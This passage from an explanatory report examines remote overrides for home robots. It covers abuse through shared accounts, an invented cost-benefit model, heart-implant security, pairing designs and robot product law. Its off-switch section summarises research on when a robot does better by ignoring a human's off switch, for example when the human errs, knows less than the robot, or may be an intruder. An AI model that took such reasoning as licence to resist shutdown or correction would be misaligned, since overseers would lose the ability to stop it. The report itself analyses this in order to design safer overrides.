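His answer is less convincing for a humanoid than for a laptop. The people who rely on a robot's lock include a visitor standing next to it and whoever buys it second-hand, and they want the lock to protect them from injury. But the two parts of the override can be separated, so a robot could let its owner change the software while still reporting truthfully that someone has changed it. A separate controller that neither key can alter could limit speed and force. Owners would have less freedom than Schoen proposed, but Narayanan and the Moxie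 families would have had what they needed.

### Who counts as the owner in a shared home?

Owner override assumes that a robot has one owner and that the owner acts in the household's interest. But the buyer, the app account holder and the people who live with the robot may all be different people, and the maker's server treats the account holder as the owner.

*"A Stalker's Paradise"* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) studied how abusive partners use technology, drawing on 89 participants, including survivors and the professionals who support them. Many of the abusers needed no technical skill. The researchers use the term "UI-bound adversary" for a person who logs in normally and does harm through the ordinary user interface. Some abusers had bought the device or set up the account themselves, and others knew or guessed their partner's password.

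None of the locks in this section stops an abuser who has the household's account. The abuser passes authentication because the password is correct, and authorisation because the robot belongs to that account. Firmware checks also pass because the firmware is genuine. Matic encrypts video between the phone and the robot, which protects it from Matic and from strangers, but not from an abuser who holds the phone.

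Connected homes already have this problem. Nellie Bowles's 2018 New York Times article, *Thermostats, Locks and Lights, Digital Tools of Domestic Abuse*, describes women whose air conditioning switched off by itself, whose door code changed daily, or whose doorbell rang when nobody was there. The person responsible had often installed the devices and kept control of them after moving out. These accounts came from interviews, so they don't show how common the problem is, and they concern thermostats, locks and cameras, not robots.

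A robot could make this kind of abuse worse, because the account holder can send its camera from room to room. Even a vacuum without a camera keeps a cleaning history and a map, which might reveal that somebody has moved a bed into the spare room. A parent who has moved out could use a companion robot to listen to a child's conversations with the other parent. A guest may not know that the host can watch through the robot from another city, and has no account to check this with.

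The person at risk often has less control than the abuser. If only the main account can remove users, a partner who stays in the home may have to factory-reset the robot to remove someone who has left. Bowles reported that an abuser may become more violent after noticing that a device has gone offline. Advice to unplug the robot can therefore be unsafe without a wider plan.

Physical presence is a useful test of who should control the robot only in some homes. A button on the robot that ended every remote session and removed every account would help a woman whose former partner had moved out, but if they still lived together, he could press it and take sole control. A safer button would let anyone in the room disconnect the robot without changing the accounts. The robot could also show on its body when someone is connected and which account they are using, so that a child or guest would not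 need the app to find out.

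## When is a remote override worth its risk?

A remote override is worth its risk when the harm that only it can prevent is greater than the harm intruders are likely to do with it. No good public figures exist for either harm in home robots, so a calculation cannot settle the question for a particular model. Even a simple calculation shows which facts matter most, though, and the main one is whether a single break-in gives an intruder access to one robot or the whole fleet.

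### A model with invented numbers

Consider one robot over one year:

benefit = chance that only a remote override prevents a harm × cost of that harm

cost = chance that an intruder captures the fleet × share of robots misused × harm to each

The word "only" is important. If somebody in the room could have pressed the stop button, the remote override earns no credit.

The numbers in this example are invented. A maker has 10,000 robots in use. Each year, one robot in 1,000 causes trouble that only a remote override can stop, such as leaning on a kitchen tap while the family is away, and each override saves $2,000. There is also a 2% chance each year that an intruder takes control of the fleet and misuses half of the robots, doing $500 of harm with each.

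benefit = 0.001 × $2,000 = $2

cost = 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5

Based on these numbers, the maker should leave the override out. Its expected costs and benefits would be equal if the yearly chance of capture were 0.8%, because 0.008 × 0.5 × $500 = $2.

A fleet that has never been captured could still have a yearly chance of capture above the 0.8% threshold. By a common statistical rule of thumb, ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 375 fleet-years without a capture. Twenty similar makers would need almost 19 years to accumulate that many. In 2026, researchers found ways into the fleets of at least four makers (DJI, SharkNinja, Yarbo and Energize Lab), so usable flaws are not rare. It is unknown how often a criminal would find one first.

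Across the fleet, an expected cost of $5 per robot comes to $50,000 a year, but all of that harm comes from rare events. On average, in one year out of 50, an intruder misuses 5,000 robots and does $2.5 million of harm. The benefit is steady, at about ten rescues a year worth $20,000 in total. Over a ten-year product life there is an 82% chance that no intruder captures the override, so most makers in this position would see only the rescues and wrongly conclude that the override had been worth its risk.

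Now suppose each robot has its own key, and an intruder has to break into robots one at a time. Each robot has a 0.2% chance of being captured each year, and the intruder misuses every robot captured.

cost = 0.002 × $500 = $1

The benefit is still $2, so the conclusion reverses. About 20 households a year suffer an intrusion, which harms them but will not bankrupt the maker.

The override becomes worthwhile with separate keys because the chance of misuse falls. With the shared key, each robot had a 1% chance of misuse a year (0.02 × 0.5). If separate keys had only spread the same number of captures over time, the cost would still be $5. A fall is plausible because an intruder has to repeat the work for each robot and gains much less each time, but Shark's separate certificates did not guarantee it. If fleet-wide capture remains possible, its expected cost is added to the $1, and the override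 stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a capture passes 0.4% a year.

### What the model leaves out

An average harm of $500 may be reasonable for a vacuum, but for a heavier machine it can leave out a rare catastrophe. If one of the 5,000 misused robots kills somebody, and that death is counted as $10 million, the average harm rises from $500 to $2,500 per misused robot, and the yearly cost rises from $5 to $25.

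The model also assumes a fixed chance of capture, but intruders choose their targets, and a fleet of a million robots is a better target than a fleet of 10,000. Fleet size cancels out of the cost per robot, but a larger fleet probably has a higher chance of capture.

The model also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The maker benefits from cheaper support, while a capture harms owners, as well as visitors who never agreed to the risk. A small maker may be unable to pay $2.5 million in compensation, in which case its customers bear a risk that doesn't appear in its accounts.

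The model leaves out some considerations that favour the override. Owners like being able to start the vacuum from work, for example. More importantly, a robot that takes commands through the cloud already carries most of the risk, so adding a stop command increases it only a little. The full $5 counts against the override only if the maker would otherwise have left out the cloud channel.

### What only a remote override can do

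The case for a remote override is strongest when the owner is out and cannot reach the button on the robot's body. A stuck mower can dig up a lawn or overheat, and a housework robot can leave a tap running for hours.

An override also helps when the robot's judgement is wrong. A robot that has misread a scene may be unable to detect its mistake, because it would have to rely on the same software that made it. A person looking through the camera can see that the robot has mistaken a passport for rubbish and is carrying it to the bin.

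A remote override can also be worth its risk in an urgent recall. If a maker learns on a Friday that a battery can catch fire, a remote command can keep every robot from charging that evening. Letters and emails take longer, and some owners never read them.

All three cases for a remote override are valid, but each justifies less than it seems to. An override helps absent owners only if they notice the problem, and few people monitor their robot vacuum while they're out. A maker can get part of the benefit without a remote channel, for example with a timer that stops a robot after ten minutes without progress. A recall command only needs to stop the robot, so it doesn't justify a login that can also steer it.

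### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal argument that a well-designed robot should have an incentive to let a person stop it. The paper models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

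Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that tidying a desk is worth $10 to its owner, and a 40% chance that it does $10 of damage by muddling important papers. (These figures are invented too.)

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2 |
| Switch off | $0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $0 = $6 |

Waiting is best because the owner knows whether the action would be harmful and will stop it only if it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm.

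The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. An owner who tossed a coin to decide would let the robot tidy half the time, whatever the consequences, so waiting would be worth only $1 and the robot should ignore the switch. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

A designer can make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it accepts correction more readily, but the robot will then do less useful work. The loss grows when the robot has many actions to choose from, as a humanoid would.

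An owner using a remote override may also have less information than the robot, because the owner sees only what the camera shows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to players with different information, and shows that the robot can then do better by not waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational.

For home robots, the larger problem is that the game assumes the person at the switch has the right to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision with a lightning strike, which switches the robot off at random. An intruder can be worse than lightning by deliberately stopping useful actions and allowing harmful ones. In the desk example, waiting for such an intruder's decision would be worth 0.4 × −$10, or −$4.

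One proof about when a robot should wait for a person's decision also applies to impostors, although it does not model them. If the robot's uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve, waiting is a mistake when the person is, on average, more likely to press the off switch as the action becomes more valuable. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds an adversary, but as the robot's opponent in the game. The human whom the robot can ask for advice is still genuine.

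If there is a 10% chance that the person at the switch is the intruder described above, waiting is worth 0.9 × $6 − 0.1 × $4 = $5, which is still better than acting at once. Waiting stops being the best choice when the chance reaches 40%. But a real override usually lets its user direct the robot as well as approve or stop its actions, so an intruder could order something far more harmful than tidying the desk badly.

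Letting the robot judge whether a command comes from an impostor would be unwise, because a robot that was confidently wrong about the papers could also be confidently wrong about who was telling it to stop. A separate authentication system avoids this problem, since the validity of a key doesn't depend on the robot's assessment of the command. The game therefore supports giving the owner a switch, but not one that strangers can access.

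### Implanted heart devices

Doctors and engineers have argued for nearly two decades over this trade-off in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. These devices correct dangerous heart rhythms with small pulses or a strong shock, and many have a radio so that a clinic can read and adjust them.

*Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes two opposite scenarios. In the first, an unconscious patient arrives alone at a foreign hospital, and the staff use standard equipment to read the implant and change its settings. This could save the patient's life, but an attacker with the same equipment could also read and change the implant. In the second, the implant obeys only people the patient has approved. This locks out attackers along with emergency staff, who may need to turn off a defibrillator before they can operate safely.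 A back door for hospitals is the obvious compromise, but the paper points out that an attacker could use it too.

An implant could instead relax its security when it detects an emergency. *IMDfence* (2020) warns that an intruder might trick the device into doing this while the patient is well.

Doctors have long had a simpler override for implanted defibrillators. Holding a magnet over the device suspends its shocks, and any clinician can do it without a password. The device still paces a slow heart, and it can normally deliver shocks again once the magnet is removed. According to *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, newer Abbott models sound a tone when the magnet takes effect and a higher one when it is removed.

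Even the magnet override has problems. In *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025) tested 23 devices on a heart simulator. All seven Biotronik defibrillators did not respond to the magnet for five to seven minutes after a clinician's equipment finished reading them. They also switched their shocks back on after eight hours under the magnet, which could distress a dying patient whose family thought the shocks had been turned off. The other makers' defibrillators did neither. An override that nearby objects can trigger can also go off by accident, and *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* notes reports of interference from phones and tablets.

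*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) reports how 13 heart patients responded to mock-ups of eight security systems. Of the 11 whose answers could be compared, none disliked a reader that staff had to hold against the patient's body, though only three actively liked it. Three also liked a device that allowed open access when it sensed an emergency, but two disliked it. Some patients objected that this device would change mode without telling them, or that it had no manual override. Eleven people cannot represent all patients, but their complaints would apply equally well to a robot.

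In 2019, after researchers found that the radio link in some Medtronic heart implants had no encryption or authentication, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised people to keep using it. The FDA concluded in *Cybersecurity vulnerabilities affecting Medtronic implantable cardiac devices* that the benefits of remote monitoring outweighed the practical risk of an attack. Medtronic (2019) listed those benefits as earlier detection of abnormal heart rhythms, fewer hospital visits and better survival.

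Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, examined all 18 of the FDA's cybersecurity warnings from 2013 to January 2025 and found no reported injuries or deaths, although 17 of the warnings concerned flaws rated as highly severe. The evidence of benefit is weaker. *Remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices using smart device interface* reports that trials conflict on whether remote monitoring reduces deaths or hospital stays for heart failure. So even a regulator with far better data than any robot maker is still unsure of the benefits.

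Repairing a remote channel carries its own risk. In 2017, Abbott released new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers so that they would accept commands only from authorised equipment. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* gives the failure rates from earlier updates as 0.003% for complete loss of function and 0.023% for loss of settings. At those rates, updating every pacemaker would have stopped about 14 from working and erased the settings of 107, to prevent an attack that nobody had reported. The American Hospital Association explains that the update took about three minutes and required a visit to a clinic. Requiring a visit was slow, but it meant a professional was present if something failed.

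Remote access is easier to justify for an implant than for a robot. An owner can unplug a robot, but removing an implant takes surgery that can itself be fatal, which is why Halperin and colleagues consider well-made updates the safest kind of recall for some devices. A robot can also hurt anyone it reaches, while an implant can hurt only its wearer. The magnet is still a good model for robots, because a stop button on a humanoid's body would likewise let a paramedic halt it without the owner's password.

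James, Schmitt and colleagues argue in *Balancing Security and Safety*, a 2026 review, that each kind of emergency access to an implant moves risk from one group to another. Proximity-based access leaves the risk with the patient, since anyone nearby counts as authorised. Emergency codes shift it to the clinician, who has to remember one under stress, and manufacturer approval adds delay. The review relies more on reasoning from other fields than on measurements of implants, but its point is useful for robots too, because a designer who adds an override also decides who will suffer if it goes wrong.

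### Designs between open access and none

A robot has to be able to identify its owner before it can refuse commands from anyone else. In *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), Stajano and Anderson proposed a way to do this. They wanted to stop a burglar from unlocking somebody's back door with a remote control bought in the same shop as the owner's. A duckling follows the first moving, noisy thing it sees after hatching. Similarly, a new device would accept whoever first gave it a secret key as its owner, and would obey no one else from then on.

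The key would pass through an electrical contact when the owner touched the controller to the device. This needs no encryption, because nothing travels by radio, and it leaves no doubt about which two devices have paired. Before selling the device, the owner orders it to "die", which wipes the key and lets it "hatch" again for the buyer. The owner can also send it a list of other people it may deal with.

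Stajano and Anderson suggested dividing a device's memory in two. Their example was a hospital thermometer that erases its record of the patient after each use but keeps its calibration, which the user cannot alter. In a robot, the protected part could hold the limits on speed and force, so that neither a new owner nor an intruder with the owner's key could change them.

One proposed answer to lost keys is to let someone such as the manufacturer hold a master password that can make a device wipe itself and accept a new owner. This is less convincing for a fleet. If one password works on every robot, a thief who steals it can wipe them all and then claim any robot within reach. A reset button inside the case would be safer, though a burglar could press it.

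Pairing can also be made hard to miss. *Using Vibration for Secure Pairing With Implantable Medical Devices* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which someone presses a vibrating controller against the chest several times, and both devices derive a shared secret from the movement. Pairing took less than five seconds, and the system accepted no impostors and rejected a genuine user once in 192 attempts. The 24 participants wore a simulated implant, so these figures may not carry over to real patients. The idea is that people can object to a pairing they can feel. A robot could similarly refuse to pair unless someone is holding its hand or pressing its head.

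Touch establishes who the owner is, but the owner still needs a safe way to give others access. Halperin and colleagues suggested giving a technician a signed permission that covers particular functions for a fixed time. An owner could issue one from the robot's app, opening a temporary tunnel much like the one Yarbo promised. The robot would need a trustworthy clock because, as Stajano and Anderson warned, someone with an expired permission could set the clock back and use the permission again.

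The table compares these designs with several others that makers could combine with them.

| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing by touch | Strangers taking over by radio, as in UniPwn | Cloud flaws; anyone who can handle the robot | A walk to the robot for each new phone |
| Separate keys | One stolen key opening every robot, as with Hookii's mowers | Servers that don't check ownership | Almost nothing |
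| Per-robot permission | One customer's login reaching other homes, as with DJI's Romo | Theft of the owner's own login | Some effort when adding relatives or selling the robot |
| Temporary tunnel opened by the owner | Uninvited support access, as with Yarbo | Break-ins while it is open; owners tricked into opening it | Slower repairs, and none while the owner is unreachable |
| Limited commands | Reprogramming through a command channel, as with Shark | Misuse of the commands that remain | Fewer remote features and repairs |
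| Local priority | A remote sender cancelling a stop that someone in the room has set | Harm when nobody is home | Anyone in the house can interrupt the robot |
| Visible signals and logs | Secret use, such as silent watching through an Ecovacs camera | Harm done before anyone notices | False alarms, and a record of household activity |

Separate keys and per-robot permission inconvenience the owner so little that a remote override is hard to defend without them. Matic uses both. The other designs remove some function, so their value depends on the robot. Limiting remote commands to "stop" and "return to the charger" would hardly affect the owner of a vacuum, but would rule out teleoperation on a humanoid.

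Local priority means a person beside the robot outranks anyone elsewhere. This suits most emergencies, since that person can usually see more and is the one in danger. But it lets a burglar switch off a robot that the absent owner is using to look around the house.

Signals and logs give people a chance to react and make misuse riskier for insiders, though they don't prevent it by themselves. Halperin and colleagues proposed that a medical implant should beep or vibrate whenever outside equipment connects or changes an important setting. They also wanted a log that nobody could alter undetected. They added that a log is meaningless if the sender can claim any identity, so the log has to record a key that the sender has proved it holds. The signal also needs protection from tampering, which the Ecovacs camera warning lacked.

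Returning to the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, different designs reduce different parts of the cost:

| Change to the original example | Yearly benefit per robot | Yearly cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $5 |
| Separate keys, with a 0.2% chance of capture for each robot | $2 | $1 |
| Limited commands, so each misuse does $100 of harm | $2 | $1 |
| Temporary tunnels, with 1% open at any time and half the rescues lost | $1 | $0.10 |

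The tunnels offer the most benefit relative to their risk, because an intruder who breaks into the maker's server finds only 100 robots connected. That assumes the maker notices the break-in quickly. An intruder who stayed on the server for a year could wait for each owner to ask for help, and would reach many more robots. The tunnels also don't allow the rescues that matter most to absent owners, who may not know that anything is wrong and so will not open a tunnel. A maker could keep those rescues by adding a separate command that can only stop the robot.

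## What do product laws require of remote access?

Product laws mostly let a maker omit remote channels from a home robot, or keep them if it protects them. The main exception is in the European Union (EU), where a self-driving machine such as a lawn mower may need a link for remote supervision. EU law will also require makers to be able to repair security flaws, though not necessarily over the internet. In the United States, a 2026 rule bars most new foreign-made robots that have a network connection, so leaving the connection out may let a foreign maker sell a robot that it otherwise could not.

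### Which EU rules cover which robots?

| EU rules | Start date | Vacuum | Mower | Home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Covered if it can reach the internet | Covered if it can reach the internet | Covered if it can reach the internet |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Covered if connected | Covered if connected | Covered if connected |
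| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Normally excluded | Covered | Unclear |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Covered if connected | Covered if connected | Covered if connected |

The radio equipment rules require internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. They also cover a device that reaches the internet through another device, as the HOBOT window cleaner does through a phone. They do not require a maker to include any particular channel.

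The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats robots differently according to their purpose. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's radio or low-voltage rules already cover them. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive counts vacuum cleaners as household appliances, but not electrical gardening machinery. On the same reading, the new regulation covers robot mowers but not robot vacuums.

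A humanoid may or may not count as an appliance. 1X sells NEO for housework, which suggests that it is one, but a maker that sold the same model to both homes and factories would find that harder to argue. If home humanoids count as appliances, a 30 kg robot that can open the front door will be exempt from control-system rules that apply to a mower. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation partly fills this gap because it treats protection against malicious outsiders as part of a consumer product's safety, but its requirements are much less specific.

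### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products that connect directly or indirectly to another device or a network. It also covers the maker's own cloud service if the product needs that service to work, so its duties extend to message brokers like DJI's. A vacuum that takes updates through a cable would probably be covered too, but one with no data connection would not.

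Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers must then sell products in a secure default configuration and design them "to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). This does not ban remote control. The duties depend on a risk assessment, and a maker can easily justify an app for a vacuum but would have more trouble justifying a debugging service left open on the home network, or a permanent support tunnel that staff rarely use.

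Makers must also protect commands, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. If Yarbo's updates undid owners' password changes, as Makris said, they would be difficult to defend under that wording. A maker might argue that the owner authorised all changes by accepting the terms of service, but nobody can have tested that argument yet because the duty has not started.

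The act also requires free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where applicable, updates should install automatically by default, and owners can opt out or postpone them. Security fixes should come separately from new features where technically feasible. This rule discourages packages like Yarbo's firmware 3.13.7, which combined security fixes with other changes.

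Makers already have to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty also covers products that went on sale before it began.

That duty covers only flaws that someone has maliciously exploited. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw on his own robot has not done that, so SharkNinja probably would not have had to report the flaw during its 20-week wait in 2026, even if the duty had already applied. The Ecovacs hijackings of 2024 probably would have required a report, at least once the company had good evidence of how the intruders got past the PIN. Makers must also report severe security incidents, which could include a stolen signing key or a break-in at their servers.

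### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that barely addressed intruders. An amendment that took effect in May 2026 added emergency procedures for goods needed in a crisis, but did not change the regulation's application date or its control-system rules.

Several requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation match failures in real robots. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A remote-controlled machine must respond only to its intended control units, but a stranger in Germany could steer Yarbo's mowers. The machine must also stop if it receives no validation signal within a set time, which makes a regular "heartbeat" signal a legal requirement for remote driving.

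The regulation also requires an autonomous machine to carry out its safety functions by itself even when someone is giving it orders remotely, so a command to start mowing should not be able to switch off obstacle detection. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing the stop must not restart the machine.

"Where relevant", an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person elsewhere receive information and control the machine in limited ways. That person may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. This resembles the limited-command channel that some security designers recommend, although it includes starting as well as stopping.

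If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. A mower supervised through the maker's cloud would therefore have to stop whenever an outage or a jammer cut the link.

The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this applies to stopping the machine as well as starting it, so an owner at the office could not start or stop the mower without a camera view of the garden. A maker that wanted to offer supervision away from home would have to add a live camera, whose feed is one of the things an intruder most wants to capture.

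### Where the duties pull apart

The duty to limit external interfaces favours fewer channels, while the duties to update and supervise favour more. These duties conflict when a maker wants one permanent internet connection to do everything, but separating the functions mostly resolves the conflict.

Updates need a route into the robot, but that route can be a cable or a nearby phone. The preference for automatic updates is harder to meet this way. A maker could argue that automatic updates are not "applicable" to a robot with no internet connection. A regulator might answer that ordinary households do not install updates by hand, and that the maker chose to leave the connection out. The maker's argument is stronger for a simple robot than for a humanoid.

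The regulation requires remote supervision but does not require an internet connection. A handset that works across the garden could meet the requirement and would expose the mower to far fewer people than a cloud account does.

Record-keeping creates a smaller conflict. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software and keep a log of interventions and new safety software for five years. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires security logs but lets the user opt out, and it limits personal data to what the product needs. A mower that kept a short record of software changes, without the owner's location or camera images, could probably satisfy both laws.

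### One robot mower under the EU rules

Consider a mower that goes on sale in January 2028, when all these rules apply. It has an app, a 4G modem, a camera and a support tunnel. This is how the rules appear to treat each channel:

| Channel | Could the maker drop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Support tunnel | Yes | No rule gives the maker's staff a right or duty to log in |
| Remote steering | Yes | Supervision does not include steering |
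| Owner's commands through the cloud | Yes, if any required supervision uses another link | The regulation does not specify the internet |
| 4G modem | Yes, on the same condition | Wi-Fi or a local radio could replace it |
| Automatic internet updates | Probably | The maker must still offer another way to install repairs |
| Supervisory link | Only if supervision is not "relevant" | Otherwise the mower must not run without it |

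The last row matters most, and it depends on the maker's risk assessment. A small mower in a fenced garden, with a guarded blade and good obstacle detection, might not need supervision. An exemption would be harder to justify for a 90 kg tracked machine on land that visitors can enter. If the small mower is exempt, its maker could lawfully sell it with a stop button, a keypad and a cable port, but no radio.

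A maker that keeps every remote channel also complies with the law if it secures each one. The EU rules make poorly secured channels more expensive to offer, but they don't treat remote control itself as a problem.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's rules are simpler and ask for less. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, makers of consumer connected products have had three main duties since 29 April 2024:

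- Each product's password must be unique, or the user must set it.
- The maker must publish a contact for people who want to report security flaws.
- The maker must publish how long it will provide security updates.

The three duties appear to apply to connected vacuums, mowers and humanoids for the home. They address faults like Yarbo's shared root password and missing security contact. But they do not require a server to check who owns a robot, so a maker could satisfy all three and still have a flaw like the one in DJI's broker. They also do not require a maker to limit attack surfaces or let owners close a support tunnel.

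UK law requires a maker to state an update period but sets no minimum length, so a maker can easily omit remote channels. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### The United States

No general federal law sets security standards for home robots. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. The federal government's main consumer measure is the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created in 2024. The label's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025.

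The binding rule restricts robots by where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. It acted on a White House panel's finding that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". New models on the list cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before sale.

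K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the FCC's definition of a covered robot. Such a robot moves over the ground, operates at a distance from a person, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including its dock. It also has a sensor, software that controls it, and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* suggests that the ban may have included vacuums by accident, but the FCC has since confirmed that it covers both vacuums and mowers.

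The ban does not cover a foreign-made vacuum with only an infrared handset, because the vacuum has no network connection. It might also not cover a robot with a slow radio link that carries only a stop command. The rule gives foreign makers a reason to leave out remote channels, but most will probably seek an exemption rather than sell a robot without an app.

The listing is poorly targeted as a security measure because it depends on where a robot is built, regardless of the maker's nationality. It covers vacuums that an American brand builds abroad but not a badly secured robot built in Ohio. The Department of War can exempt a device, but applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The listing also excludes American-made robots if US components exceed 65% of the total. That threshold rises to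 75% in 2029, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* and the procurement regulation that sets the test, though K&L Gates gives 70%.

The White House panel relied on real incidents, including the Romo flaw, UniPwn and the back door in Unitree's Go1. But K&L Gates is wrong to place the 7,000 exposed Romos "inside American homes", because DJI did not sell the Romo in the United States.

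The FCC granted the first exemptions on 9 September, for four Husqvarna mowers, according to *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (Vacuum Wars, 2026). According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing does not affect robots people already own, and shops may keep selling models the FCC approved earlier. The headline *Your Husqvarna Robot Lawn Mower May Have Been Illegal In The US* (Greenbaum, 2026) therefore overstates the listing's effect.

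Under rules from 2025, a maker cannot modify equipment once it is on the Covered List, which would have stopped security patches for robots already in use. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day as the listing, allows software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. Unless the FCC extends the waiver, a vacuum bought in 2026 could stop receiving updates after less than three years. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the FCC first granted for a robot in October 2026.

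### Bills in Congress

Two further measures were still bills when news outlets reported on them in the summer of 2026. The GUARD Act, introduced in June, would make security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries that the US treats as adversaries. Any robot they had not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on the act in July. The House passed the second bill, which would stop the US military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

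The GUARD Act covers fewer kinds of robot and fewer countries than the FCC's listing, so for now it would add little for households. It would mainly write the policy into statute, which a later administration could not reverse by itself.

Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, John Moolenaar, as saying that Chinese-made robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". Apart from the espionage purpose, this fairly describes the Go1's hidden connection, but it has not been established for Chinese robots in general. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) puts China's share of the humanoid market at about 85%, so the claim covers most of the world's humanoids.

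### Enforcement

In September 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys. Apitor's app had let another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The case did not involve a hijacked robot. The $500,000 penalty was suspended because Apitor could not pay it.

In October 2026 the FCC barred two products that contained parts from a Huawei subsidiary, but Wiley does not identify either as a robot. It is unclear whether any EU or UK authority has penalised a maker for selling robots that strangers could take over.
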